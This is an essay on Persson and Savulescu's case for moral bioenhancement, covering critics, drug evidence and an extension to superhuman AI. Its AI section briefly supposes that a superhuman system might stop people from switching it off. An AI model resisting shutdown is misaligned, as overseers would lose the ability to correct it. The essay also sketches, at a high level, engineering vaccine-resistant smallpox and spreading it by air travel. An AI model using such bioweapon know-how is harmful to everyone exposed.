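# Persson and Savulescu's "Unfit for the Future" and its extension to superhuman AI

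## Why Persson and Savulescu think humans are unfit for powerful technology

In their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson (University of Gothenburg) and Julian Savulescu (University of Oxford) argue that humans now have the technology to destroy themselves but still have moral motives suited to life in small groups. They conclude that humans ought to look for ways to strengthen those motives, including drugs and genetic changes. They first made the case in a 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement, which means improving mental capacities such as memory and reasoning. They defended it against critics in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), condensed the book into a short article, also called *Unfit for the future* (2012), and restated the position in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017). In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), they returned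 to it to criticize the philosopher William MacAskill's optimism about the far future.

Across these texts the argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is generally easier to cause great harm than to do equal good, and technology widens the gap.
2. Since the middle of the twentieth century some people have had the power to end worthwhile life on Earth for good, and more people are acquiring such power.
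3. Human moral motives evolved in small groups with simple tools. They are strong towards family, friends and the near future, and weak beyond.
4. People with such motives are likely to bring about a catastrophe, either because a few of them attack or because most of them fail to restrain themselves.
5. Humanity cannot give the technology up, because billions of people need it for a decent life.
6. Moral education has improved people too slowly.
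7. So people ought to look for other means of moral enhancement as well (that is, of strengthening a person's motivation to do, for its own sake, what they think they morally ought to do), and biomedical means are among those worth exploring.

Premise 6 is open to doubt. Persson and Savulescu observe that morals have improved little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, at least compared with technology. Yet in the same paper they quote Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, rather than 100 million, if they had killed at the rate of a typical tribal society. That twentyfold fall happened without drugs to improve morals. They reply that a lower average rate of killing is little comfort, because weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could wipe out all life.

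### The ease of harming

Most people who drive in a city could kill several others on any day by steering into a crowd. Very few could save as many lives that day, and most will never have the chance. Persson and Savulescu use this example to introduce their claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit. First, the harm a person can do is generally greater, since they can kill more people than they could save and cause pain more intense than any pleasure they could give. Second, there are more ways to do harm. A living body keeps functioning only while countless conditions hold, and removing any one of them can stop it, whereas improving it means finding a new condition that fits with nearly all the rest. Arbitrary interference is therefore much more likely to do damage than good.

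To support their claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them, Persson and Savulescu cited the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which one man killed 32 people in a couple of minutes. They said it is almost never possible to save 32 lives so fast. The bioethicist John Harris thought the claim absurd. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he cited Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit with 290 people aboard. He also cited vaccination, which wiped out smallpox, a disease that had killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century alone.

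Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save the plane only because somebody was trying to blow it up. Rescuers, unlike attackers, have to wait for a threat. Eradicating smallpox took medical research and a ten-year programme in every country, whereas colonists in America and Australia spread the disease with infected blankets. Charity is a harder case for them, because they concede that most people in rich countries could fairly easily save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the best aid agencies. They respond that this depends on huge global inequality and on agencies that other people built, and that a fair comparison would imagine "harm agencies" selling cheap ways to kill. But that only explains why the opportunity exists. Doing a great deal of good is still easy too for a well-paid person in the world as it is, so their general claim looks weaker than they make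 it sound.

Persson and Savulescu also argue that a rescuer benefits a woman less than a killer would harm her, because killing her is enough to deprive her of all the good in her future, while saving her is only one of many conditions for that good. This is hard to reconcile with their definition in the same paper, on which to benefit somebody is to leave them better off than they would have been without the act. If a swimmer saves the woman from drowning and she lives another forty years, the swimmer has made a difference of forty years, the same as a killer would have made by taking those years from her. The swimmer may deserve only a share of the praise for those years, but that doesn't change how much the woman benefited.

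The danger argument needs only the narrower claim that some harms are so large and permanent that nobody could make up for them. Persson and Savulescu call the extreme case ultimate harm, which means making worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. They assume that future lives would on the whole be worth living, and they give ultimate harm an indefinitely high disvalue because it would prevent an indefinitely large number of those lives. No benefit matches it. Harris had objected that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, a good person can save it just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu agree, but reply that the rescuer has not secured the future, since another madman or an asteroid may threaten the world tomorrow. Harris himself wrote that there is "no such thing as *ensuring* safety".

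This asymmetry survives the objections, but it does not show how likely ultimate harm is, and these texts offer little evidence on that. Persson and Savulescu cite the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation has at most an even chance of surviving the century, but concede that it may be exaggerated. In his *Book review* (2012) of *Unfit for the Future*, Kaj Sotala found that the book says too little about the dangers of climate change and weapons of mass destruction to persuade a newcomer that they are extreme. Even a war that killed billions would not be ultimate harm if the survivors recovered.

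### Motives from small groups

Even when harm is easy to cause, someone has to cause it, and MacAskill has argued that people rarely do bad things just because they are bad but sometimes do good things just because they are good. Persson and Savulescu agree, but they think this is little reassurance, because people who care mainly about themselves and those close to them will harm others as a means to smaller benefits, as a side effect, or by mistake.

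Persson and Savulescu explain this narrow concern for others in evolutionary terms. For most of the species' roughly 150,000 years, they say, people lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that affected only their surroundings. Natural selection favoured altruism towards kin, who carry many of the same genes, and regular contact and cooperation bred sympathy for others in the group. Free-riders would easily have exploited anyone who helped strangers indiscriminately. As a result, people favour those close to them and readily mistrust outsiders.

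Persson and Savulescu describe three further weaknesses. First, people are biased towards the near future. They feel relieved when a surgeon postpones a painful operation by a day, even though it is almost as certain to happen. Second, people are insensitive to numbers. They feel about as much sympathy for one suffering person as for a hundred, although helping a hundred may take a hundred times the effort. Third, people feel responsible mainly for what they themselves cause. Someone who tramples a lawn alone feels guilty, but when many people wear it away by crossing it now and then, each feels almost no guilt.

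The evolutionary explanation is a hypothesis, and Persson and Savulescu present it as one. Premise 4 requires only that people have these biases now. The evolutionary explanation serves to suggest that the biases have a biological basis that medicine might be able to change.

### A few people with terrible weapons

Biological weapons are far easier to make than nuclear bombs, and Persson and Savulescu think a single person could produce one. Their main example is an Australian experiment in which scientists inadvertently created a strain of mousepox that killed almost all infected mice, and then published the work on the internet. Because mousepox resembles smallpox, they suggest that a terrorist group might use such knowledge to engineer a smallpox that resists the current vaccine and kills nearly everyone it infects, whereas the natural disease killed about 30%. Members of the group could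 then fly around the world releasing it. Symptoms take one to two weeks to appear, so the disease would have spread widely before anybody noticed. The risk to humans is inferred from the similarity of the two viruses, but the general worry does not depend on this case. In 2011 they also listed nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and cyberterrorism as means of destruction that perhaps millions of people would acquire this century.

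The moral failing here is chiefly the malevolence or derangement of a few people, but the ordinary weaknesses also contribute. A government may use such weapons for its own side's power or wealth, and people who kill at a distance don't see the blood that would normally hold them back.

To illustrate how much better motives would help, suppose N people have access to a catastrophic weapon and each independently has probability p of using it during some period. The chance that nobody uses it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

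| People with access (N) | Probability for each (p) | Chance of at least one use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 950,000 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 9.5% |

With 100,000 people, making everyone half as dangerous barely lowers the risk, and getting it down to 10% requires making everyone about 95 times less dangerous. A treatment that removed all danger from 90% of these people but left the rest unchanged would still leave a risk of about 63%. Even a twentyfold cut in everyone's dangerousness, the same size as the fall in war deaths that Pinker describes, would leave a risk of about 39%.

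When p is small, the risk depends on the product of N and p. Keeping the weapon from 99 people in every 100 therefore reduces the risk as much as making everyone a hundred times less likely to use it, and the last row of the table shows that a tenfold cut in both has the same effect as a hundredfold cut in one. So partial moral enhancement is a poor defence against this threat by itself, though it can usefully supplement limits on access. Real people also differ in p, and those with the highest p are presumably the least likely to volunteer for treatment, which helps explain why Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that moral enhancement, if safe and effective, should be compulsory. They also want legal and institutional reform, and according to Sotala, they spend only four pages of the book on whether people have a right to privacy before arguing for giving it up to stop terrorists.

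Harris borrows from Rees the global "village idiot", whose blunder could be as deadly as malice. If blunders made up half of each person's 1 in 10,000 risk, a treatment that abolished malice would still leave the overall risk at 99.3%. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence may be as great a problem, and say they claim only that moral enhancement is necessary for removing the danger, not that it is sufficient. The arithmetic doesn't support even the claim that it is necessary, because a low enough N would also remove the danger.

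### Many people with ordinary habits

The second way catastrophe could happen is through overconsumption, which doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Persson and Savulescu note that by 13 August 2015 humanity had used up what the Earth produces in a year. They put the overuse at 1.4 times the planet's yearly yield, though at a steady rate that date implies about 1.6. They think more efficient technology probably won't be enough, because people tend to spend the savings on more consumption.

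All four weaknesses make people less likely to act on climate change. Its worst effects will fall on poor countries and on people not yet born, so partiality and the bias towards the near future both weaken the motive to act. Because people are insensitive to numbers, their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the billions of victims. And each person's emissions make no detectable difference, so hardly anyone feels responsible. Savulescu and Persson add the tragedy of the commons, in which herdsmen share a pasture and none has reason to graze fewer cattle unless he can trust enough of the others to do the same. Climate change involves billions of people, so trust is scarce and cheats are hard to spot.

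The usual remedy is law, but Persson and Savulescu doubt that voters will choose it. They argue that if shared biases make each voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. This reverses the jury theorem, which defenders of democracy sometimes cite to argue that a large majority vote is almost certain to be right if each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

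The argument is clever, but it assumes that the biases prevail when people vote and, like the theorem, that voters err independently. Ecological damage also does not by itself amount to ultimate harm, so Savulescu and Persson suppose that scarcity will lead to wars with weapons of mass destruction. Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, objects that the ecological crisis is more complex than they allow.

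Still, the case for moral enhancement is in one way better for climate change than for weapons. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) separates means of ultimate harm that people built to be destructive from those that rest on apathy, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. A partial improvement can help with the second kind, without anything like the 95-fold change. If half the population cut its emissions, total emissions would fall. A modest shift in voters' concern for the future might be enough to pass a law that binds everyone, including the selfish.

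### The dispute over cognitive enhancement

In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement is dangerous unless moral enhancement accompanies it, and that effective moral enhancement was not in sight. This conclusion caused most of the early controversy. They reasoned that cleverer people would speed up science, which would put weapons of mass destruction into more hands sooner. They compared this to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which they wrote it would be "almost crazy" to accept. For people whose lives are already good, they argued, scientific advance similarly offers a small gain but slightly raises the risk of death.

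Harris thinks the reverse is true. Asteroids, new diseases and blunders do not come from bad motives, and knowledge is the best protection against all of them. If somebody engineers a new smallpox, cognitively enhanced scientists might produce a vaccine in time. In every year of delay, people also die whom faster research would have saved.

Elizabeth Fenton's objection is more damaging, because it relies only on claims that Persson and Savulescu accept. In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Fenton points out that biomedical moral enhancement requires a great deal of new science, so halting science would also halt moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2023), reach a similar result by extending Harris's worry about delay. Fenton also rejects the comparison to a lottery. She argues that the gains from science are not small for people who live with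 disease, disability or failed harvests, and that without cognitive enhancement humanity may fail to solve climate change, so holding back could itself threaten survival. Gunson and McLachlan, in *Risk, Russian-roulette and lotteries* (2013), add that Persson and Savulescu confuse risk with uncertainty, because the odds in a lottery are known and the odds here are not.

Persson and Savulescu answer that they had called scientific progress worse "in one respect", not worse all things considered. But they also speculate that technological development has been for the worse overall since humanity acquired the means of ultimate harm, and will be for as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly. They deny wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold, which would make little sense when moral enhancement depends on research. They suggest pursuing both, and channeling some of the faster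 science into moral enhancement. They have also replied to Fenton that even very slight risks of major catastrophe deserve special weight.

Harris and Fenton's reading was somewhat understandable. Fenton quotes the 2008 paper as saying that it "will be bad for us" if knowledge keeps growing even by traditional means, which sounds like more than a claim that growth would be bad in one respect. Giving special weight to ultimate harm does not justify the stronger warning either. If humanity might perish through too little knowledge as well as through too much, that weight applies to both risks, and what matters is which policy makes ultimate harm less likely overall. Persson and Savulescu have not shown that slower cognitive enhancement would make it less likely.

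Persson and Savulescu still have a narrower point that Harris does not answer, which is that better reasoning does not by itself make people want to do what they know is right. Harris himself calls people "lamentably bad" at doing it. It is unclear whether smarter defenders will outpace smarter attackers, and the answer may differ for each weapon. If attack is easier than defence, as it may be with engineered viruses, a general rise in ability could leave everyone less safe. This is a reason to care about which research goes faster and who gets the results, but not a reason to prefer less intelligent scientists. By 2024, Persson and Savulescu were writing that cognitive enhancement is perhaps also necessary, so that people can better predict the effects of their actions.

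## The duty to seek moral enhancement, and whether biomedicine could meet it

Persson and Savulescu think people have a duty to strengthen their moral motives, and not only to improve their reasoning. Their argument in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* begins with ordinary obligations and brings in the threat of catastrophe only later. It goes like this:

1. Suppose you ought to do some action A.
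2. Then you can do A, but it may be so hard that you will probably fail.
3. Some means M would make it easier for you to succeed.
4. If you ought to achieve an end, you ought to use suitable means to it, unless they are unsafe, too costly or otherwise bad enough to outweigh the benefit.
5. So if M has no such drawbacks, you ought to use it.
6. If M does not exist yet, you may also have a duty to help make it available.

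This seems right, but it doesn't favour moral enhancement over anything else that works. Someone who keeps failing to give to charity could set up a monthly bank transfer and then give whether or not she feels generous. Step 4 supports the bank transfer at least as strongly as a drug. To establish a duty to seek moral enhancement in particular, Persson and Savulescu need to add that such arrangements won't be enough to meet the most important obligations. They support this claim by pointing to the dangers of modern technology and the slowness of moral education.

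### What counts as moral enhancement

For Persson and Savulescu, moral enhancement has to make people more disposed to try to do the right thing, and to want to do it for its own sake. Swimming lessons don't count, because they only improve your chance of saving a drowning child once you try. Fear of prison doesn't count either, because it may stop a thief from stealing without making him a morally better person.

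Persson and Savulescu propose to strengthen two motives, altruism and a sense of justice. Altruism means wanting things to go well for others for their own sake. They add a sense of justice because someone moved by altruism alone might favour the largest total of well-being even if some people had far more of it than others.

In a wider sense, Persson and Savulescu would also count treatments that weakened greed or envy, or strengthened courage, since these affect whether people act on the two main motives. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) defines moral enhancement as changing yourself in a way that can reasonably be expected to give you better motives overall, and likewise suggests weakening "counter-moral emotions" such as racial aversion and violent impulses. Harris doubts that a drug could be so selective. Prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct, and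 a drug that dulled aversion in general might also dull the anger people should feel towards a torturer.

Persson and Savulescu say that even people with well-chosen motives need moral reasoning to settle whether justice means getting what you deserve, having your rights respected, or equality. People also need it to settle whether altruism should cover animals and future generations, and whether allowing harm is really less bad than causing it. Persson and Savulescu suspect that common-sense morality is wrong about several of these questions. They think people will need help to live up to a corrected morality, partly because it would demand much more of people in rich countries.

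Persson and Savulescu define moral enhancement in terms of what people think they ought to do, but they want people to do what they really ought to do. If a man thinks justice means revenge, strengthening his sense of justice may just make him more vengeful. They answer that enhancement must be combined with reasoning. But then a drug can do only part of the job, and the rest depends on the kind of moral education that they say has been too slow.

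### What the drugs do

Persson and Savulescu argue that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so biomedical treatment could in principle change them. As evidence, they note that altruism is on average stronger in women than in men, and that neither therapy nor reasoning has made psychopaths care more about others. The sex difference is weak evidence, since girls and boys also grow up differently. In an earlier passage that Harris quotes, they concede that such treatment is possible in practice "only to a very small extent".

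The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding that people can take as a nasal spray. In 2005 Kosfeld and colleagues reported that it made people more trusting in an investment game. The review *How factors of the therapeutic alliance interact with oxytocin neurotransmission in psychotherapy* describes mixed results since then. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, a large preregistered replication, Declerck and colleagues gave 677 men either 24 international units of oxytocin or a saline spray and found no effect on trust among players who had briefly met. Kroll and colleagues then tested another 211 people in a registered report and also found no evidence of an effect, even when they pooled their data with the earlier results.

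There is newer evidence that oxytocin increases trust in some people. An exploratory analysis of the Declerck data had found a possible effect in distrustful men who had no contact with the other player. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues tested this in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, a preregistered study of 359 such men, and found that oxytocin raised their trust by roughly 15%. This is a real advance on the small early studies, but trusting a stranger with money is different from caring about him.

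Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, came closer to measuring altruism. They asked people to choose between a better financial outcome with more painful electric shocks and a worse one with milder shocks. The shocks went either to the person choosing or to an anonymous stranger. When people stood to gain money, they chose the milder shocks more often for the stranger than for themselves. When they were trying to avoid a loss, this difference disappeared. In a second, preregistered study, 46 people did the task both with oxytocin and with a placebo, and oxytocin brought the difference back.

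But oxytocin also made people choose the more painful option more often overall, an effect few people would want from a moral enhancer. The measure of altruism here is how much more people spare the stranger than themselves, so it can rise even when total pain increases.

*Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (Niazi, 2026) puts oxytocin's average effect on empathy at 0.24 standard deviations, based on a meta-analysis with more than 1,100 participants. If that is right, the average person on oxytocin would score higher than about 59% of people on a placebo, compared with 50% if the drug did nothing. The confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.46, so the true effect could be close to zero. Mindfulness programmes of more than 24 hours had an effect of 0.37, though the confidence intervals overlap. MDMA (ecstasy) has a much larger effect of about 0.91 in trauma therapy, but that is an effect on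 patients' symptoms, not on how they treat others.

Oxytocin may also strengthen altruism towards one's own group rather than towards outsiders, which is the partiality Persson and Savulescu want to overcome. They cite experiments in which people who took it were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own race to save a group. Niazi also reports that it can increase cooperation within a group while making people more defensive towards outsiders.

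The problem may extend beyond oxytocin. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found that the odds of a prosocial choice were more than four times as high when people faced a member of their own group. People with generally prosocial preferences discriminated more between the groups than selfish people did, although the pattern reversed in some countries. This correlation doesn't prove that making selfish people kinder would make them more partial, but it suggests that more altruistic people don't necessarily extend their altruism more widely.

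Drugs that act on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, are the other main candidate. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, notes that advocates cite findings that changing serotonin levels can reduce aggression and make people more averse to harming others. In a more recent trial, *Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin*, researchers assigned 42 of 74 healthy volunteers to take the antidepressant citalopram for a week, with a placebo for comparison. The volunteers met partners who either split 10 pence fairly or kept it all, and rated how selfish and how harmful each partner's intentions were. Serotonin affected these impressions, but a change in how people judge others' motives doesn't show that their own motives have improved.

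### Whether research is still a duty

Persson and Savulescu call their proposal cautious. They accept that people could misuse moral bioenhancement, that it would have to accompany moral education and reforms of laws and institutions, and that it is too early to say whether anyone will find a safe and effective method. They say their claim is only that the need is great enough to make the possibility worth exploring.

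Other writers have been less careful. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and concluded that many authors overestimated what was feasible and paid remarkably little attention to safety. The problem seems to have persisted, since *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, a quantitative study of the bioethics literature, found that the most prominent papers on enhancement discuss speculative possibilities rather than existing technologies.

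The duty to explore can survive this, because people often have good reason to look for something they may not find. But in the same paper Persson and Savulescu also call it "imperative to put a lot of effort into" biomedical research, and that doesn't follow from a duty to explore. Their own principle exempts means that require too great a sacrifice, and doing this research means giving up other work the scientists could have done. The enormous disvalue of ultimate harm doesn't settle the matter, since work on vaccines or on controlling dangerous pathogens might prevent ultimate harm too. The case for putting a lot of effort into moral bioenhancement therefore depends on whether it is more likely to succeed than that other work, and it has had little success so far.

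A modest research programme still makes sense, especially as much of the work could also help patients. Specker and colleagues recommend that the debate turn to treating people with specific moral pathologies, which would be a natural place to start. The case for a larger programme would be much stronger if somebody found a drug that made people treat outsiders better for months in everyday life.

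### Freedom and feelings

Harris's main objection to such a drug, if one existed, is that it would threaten freedom. He borrows the idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks people need this freedom to fall, because there is no virtue in doing what you must.

Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement cannot curtail freedom, whether or not freedom is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix every choice. They argue that if the two are compatible, enhancement just makes people's moral reasons determine their choices more often, leaving them as free as naturally virtuous people are now. If people are instead free only because some of their choices are not fully caused, no treatment can fully control those choices.

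If a treatment only makes good conduct more likely, it avoids Harris's worry that immoral acts would become impossible, since a kinder person can still be cruel. But the second half of the dilemma is hasty, because if freedom depends on some choices being undetermined, a drug might leave fewer of them undetermined and so reduce freedom without abolishing it.

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, objects that the dilemma leaves out other people, since freedom also depends on who has power over whom. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow thinks people would be in a similar position if someone else could reshape their motives. A teacher has to be ready to give reasons, and a pupil can in principle argue back, but a drug works whether or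 not the person agrees with it. This is a serious objection to imposing enhancement on people, but, as Sparrow accepts, it has much less force when they choose it for themselves.

Sparrow also doubts that changing people's feelings makes them morally better. A few drinks may give someone the courage to do the right thing one evening, but that doesn't make alcohol a moral enhancer. Ecstasy makes people feel compassionate, but it may mislead them when they ought to follow a principle or help somebody far away. Sparrow thinks acting for the right reasons means responding to them, so that you help people because they need it and would not be moved in the same way if they didn't.

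Douglas had already replied to an even stricter view, that only reasoning can be morally good. He argued that weakening an emotion like racial aversion could still help, because such emotions interfere with reasoning. Kudlek describes a more ambitious idea from Earp and colleagues, who would improve people's ability to feel empathy when it is appropriate and suppress it when it isn't. That would answer much of Sparrow's objection, but nothing tested in the trials above comes close to doing this.

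How much this matters depends on the purpose. A drug that simply took away the desire to release a deadly virus would make the world safer even if nobody who took it deserved moral credit. But it would be a safety measure, not moral enhancement as Persson and Savulescu define it.

### Making idealists more dangerous

A more practical worry is that stronger moral motives could make some people more dangerous. Torres argues in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* that moral bioenhancement could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious agents while significantly increasing the threat from others. For example, a terrorist may sincerely believe he has a duty to kill, and Kudlek notes that suicide bombers can be altruistic in their devotion to a cause. Someone who thinks human extinction would be a mercy because it would end all suffering might become more willing to cause it if he felt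 more compassion.

Persson and Savulescu can again reply that enhancement must go together with good reasoning. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has a related worry: he fears that strengthening one moral capacity would distort people's judgement. *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?* replies that a stronger capacity need not make judgement worse, and that ordinary moral judgement is too unreliable to serve as the standard. These replies may hold for most people, but they are less reassuring about fanatics, who are the least likely to listen to the reasoning that is supposed to guide their stronger motives.

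The overall effect depends on who the dangerous people are. Suppose callous people account for 80% of the danger and misguided idealists for 20%. A treatment that halved the danger from the callous but tripled the danger from the idealists would leave the total unchanged. Torres concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. But compulsion would give the treatment to the idealists too, so it would improve safety only if it reduced the danger from others by more than it increased the danger from idealists.

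### Who would be in charge

Persson and Savulescu recognise what they call the bootstrapping problem, which is that people who are not yet morally enhanced would have to develop and apply moral enhancement. They admit that these people might misuse it, but reply that doing nothing is also very risky and that the process should become safer as more people become morally enhanced.

Sparrow thinks this is far too hopeful. It would probably be easier to make a drug that keeps people docile than one that makes them act for the right reasons, and authoritarian governments would want the first kind. Rulers might also use a bogus science of morality to claim that they were better than everyone else and deserved power. To prevent these abuses, a society would need strong democratic institutions and educated citizens who respect each other's rights. Sparrow argues that such a society could probably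 deal with war and climate change without any drugs.

That last step is doubtful, because good institutions might manage climate change and still fail to stop one person with an engineered virus. But Sparrow is right about the risk of misuse. Persson and Savulescu's reply works only if the programme starts well. If the first people to control it select for obedience, the next generation will be less able to correct the mistake, and the process will become more dangerous over time.

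### Compulsory or voluntary

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu called for compulsory moral enhancement and compared it to "education or fluoride in the water". The fluoride comparison has remained in use. *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods*, for example, considers a hypothetical programme that adds an oxytocin-like compound to the water supply to reduce hostility between groups.

Persson and Savulescu's wording is milder in the later *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, where they "do not rule out" imposing moral bioenhancement without consent, particularly on children, for whom they think it would work best. They point out that ordinary upbringing is coercive too, and even liberal states use force against murderers and thieves. But criminal law mostly punishes what people do and does not try to change their motives. These examples show that some coercion is justified, which few people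 deny, but not that a state may alter its citizens' motives.

The bioethicist Vojin Rakić accepts that moral bioenhancement may be needed but wants it to be voluntary. As *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* recounts, Rakić argues that compulsion would take away people's free will and so would itself be a form of ultimate harm. Persson and Savulescu answer that nobody has unlimited free will, and that some limits are good for people, such as their natural disgust at eating faeces. Rakić replies that free will is not a matter of degree, and that compulsory enhancement would deprive people of it altogether. His reply seems exaggerated, because people who found it harder to be cruel could still choose their work, friends and beliefs, and have lives well worth living.

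Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, make a better case by looking at politics. They fear that governments will respond to threats like home-made viruses with ever more surveillance, until humanity has to choose between extinction and totalitarianism. To avoid that choice, they propose voluntary moral bioenhancement meant to make people think further ahead and respect one another's liberty. But somebody planning an attack has no reason to volunteer. Making enhancement compulsory would not fully solve this, because a person who can hide a laboratory from the police may also be able to avoid treatment.

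*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* suggests that a voluntary programme might work without reaching everyone. Vaccination can protect unvaccinated people by breaking chains of infection, and some behaviour seems to spread much as infections do. In one study of organisations, people who experienced rudeness passed it on to others who had never met the original offender. If enough people took a moral enhancer, bad behaviour might therefore become rarer even among those who refused it. Nobody knows how many people would have to take it, and the paper concedes that persuading them to volunteer could be hard, given public reluctance over COVID-19 vaccines.

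This is more plausible for everyday selfishness than for mass murder. In the earlier case of 100,000 people with access to a catastrophic weapon, making 90% of them harmless still left a 63% risk. If the majority's good example also halved the danger from the remaining 10,000, the risk would still be about 39%. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* accepts that police and counterterrorism agencies would still have to deal with these people.

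## Applying the argument to the people who build and use superhuman AI

Persson and Savulescu have written very little about AI as a danger. In 2011 they listed it among technologies that could put destructive power into many hands, but they don't discuss it in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* or *On the prospects of longtermism*. In a 2012 summary of the argument, Persson names two ways people could end worthwhile life on Earth, by using weapons of mass destruction and by changing the climate and environment. Sotala's *Book review* and a 2014 review by Laura Crompton say the book is about the same two threats, and neither mentions AI.

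In an interview, *To Be Human is to Be Better* (Savulescu and Giannopoulou, 2025), Savulescu says he expects rich people to get the best AI, as they already get the best computers and healthcare. He also fears "machine paternalism", in which a machine decides what is good for you, and thinks this would be deeply dehumanising. He says that society in many cases seems to be on the verge of collapse, but he blames relativism, postmodernism and people's moral limitations, and doesn't suggest that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (Savulescu and Maslen, 2015) had treated AI as a possible help to moral behaviour. Other people have therefore been the ones to extend the argument to superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field.

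### Catastrophe without malice

The 2024 paper is still useful for thinking about AI because it deals with unintended harm. It replies to MacAskill's case for longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill thinks the best possible future is much more likely than the worst, since some people will aim for the best and hardly anyone will aim for the worst. Persson and Savulescu answer that a moderately bad future might still be more likely than either, and that a terrible one could come about by accident. Because harm is easier to cause than benefit, they expect unforeseen effects to be mostly bad, especially when advanced technology spreads them across the world and far into the future. Partiality adds to the danger, because people who badly want something for their own side tend to underestimate the risks.

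This leaves out that people learn from accidents. They can repeat the ones that turn out well and repair the damage from the others, so life can improve even if most accidents are harmful. But that works only while the damage can be repaired, and damage from superhuman AI may not be repairable, since a system that could outwit people might be able to stop them from switching it off.

MacAskill also thinks that a set of values can "lock in", or persist for an extremely long time. Persson and Savulescu agree, but they doubt that longtermism will lock in while people remain so partial. It would first have to become a leading ideal worldwide, and MacAskill admits that he took a long time to accept it himself. Superhuman AI weakens the claim that longtermism would first need to spread worldwide, because a small group with far more capable systems than anyone else might be able to entrench its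 values without persuading the rest of the world. That could help longtermism if the group believed in it, but it would also make everyone else depend on the group's motives.

### Better machines or better people

Rakić connected moral enhancement with AI as early as 2013, arguing in *The Choice Between Moral Enhancement and Ultimate Harm* that superhuman intelligence needs superhuman morality. His example is a "cognitively uploaded human" who would use her intelligence to overpower her competitors unless she had an equally superb moral sense. He would allow cognitive enhancement only where it leads to moral enhancement. He thinks this would work best under a liberal "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single world authority that can permanently prevent any threat to its power. He argues that states are unlikely to put moral limits on technology as long as they compete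 for scarce resources.

An uploaded human would presumably keep her human motives, so what Persson and Savulescu say about life in small groups would apply to her. It doesn't apply in the same way to a machine trained by engineers. A language model may pick up human prejudices from human writing, but nobody can work out its goals from the history of human evolution. The singleton is also a dangerous remedy, because an authority that nobody could threaten would be very hard to correct if its founders had made a mistake. Rakić is encouraged by the growth in the number of liberal states, from three in the eighteenth century to 49 after 1945, but that growth doesn't show that they are about to merge.

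Lipowicz (2017), in *Pedagogical Anthropology as Existential Risk Prevention*, would rather make technology more human than adapt humans to technology. He thinks moral bioenhancement is impractical and that a compulsory programme would be an illegitimate attack on freedom. He cites the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, who notes that scientists are far from finding a gene for virtue. Sorgner also suggests that if Schuringa had been taking a drug that reduced aggression, he might not have tackled the bomber on the flight to Detroit.

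Lipowicz borrows his alternative from John Gray Cox, who wants AI systems to settle moral questions through dialogue instead of applying one fixed principle. They would follow a "Rainbow Rule" of treating others as those others would like to be treated. This is a sensible correction to the golden rule when people have different tastes, but it would also require an AI to help a terrorist who wants to make a virus. Lipowicz also says that people must learn to think about morality in this way before the machines do. That would take moral education on a huge scale, and Persson and Savulescu think moral education has been too slow.

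*The God Test* is a 2026 interview by the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith with the writer Robert Wright about Wright's forthcoming book of the same name. Wright thinks humanity needs "at least a modest moral upgrade" to cope with AI. He argues that AI's dangers cross borders, so governments will have to cooperate much more closely, and that tribal thinking makes this harder. His main example is the attribution error. When an enemy does something bad, people put it down to his character, and when he does something good, they assume he is posing or had no choice. With friends they do the reverse. A government that thinks like this will easily mistake a rival's defensive preparations for a plan of attack.

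Wright hopes his upgrade will come partly from meditation and popular movements and partly from AI that explains how an adversary sees things, rather than from drugs or genetic changes. Much of this would not count as moral enhancement for Persson and Savulescu, because it improves people's judgement more than their motives, and a person can understand a rival's fears without caring about him.

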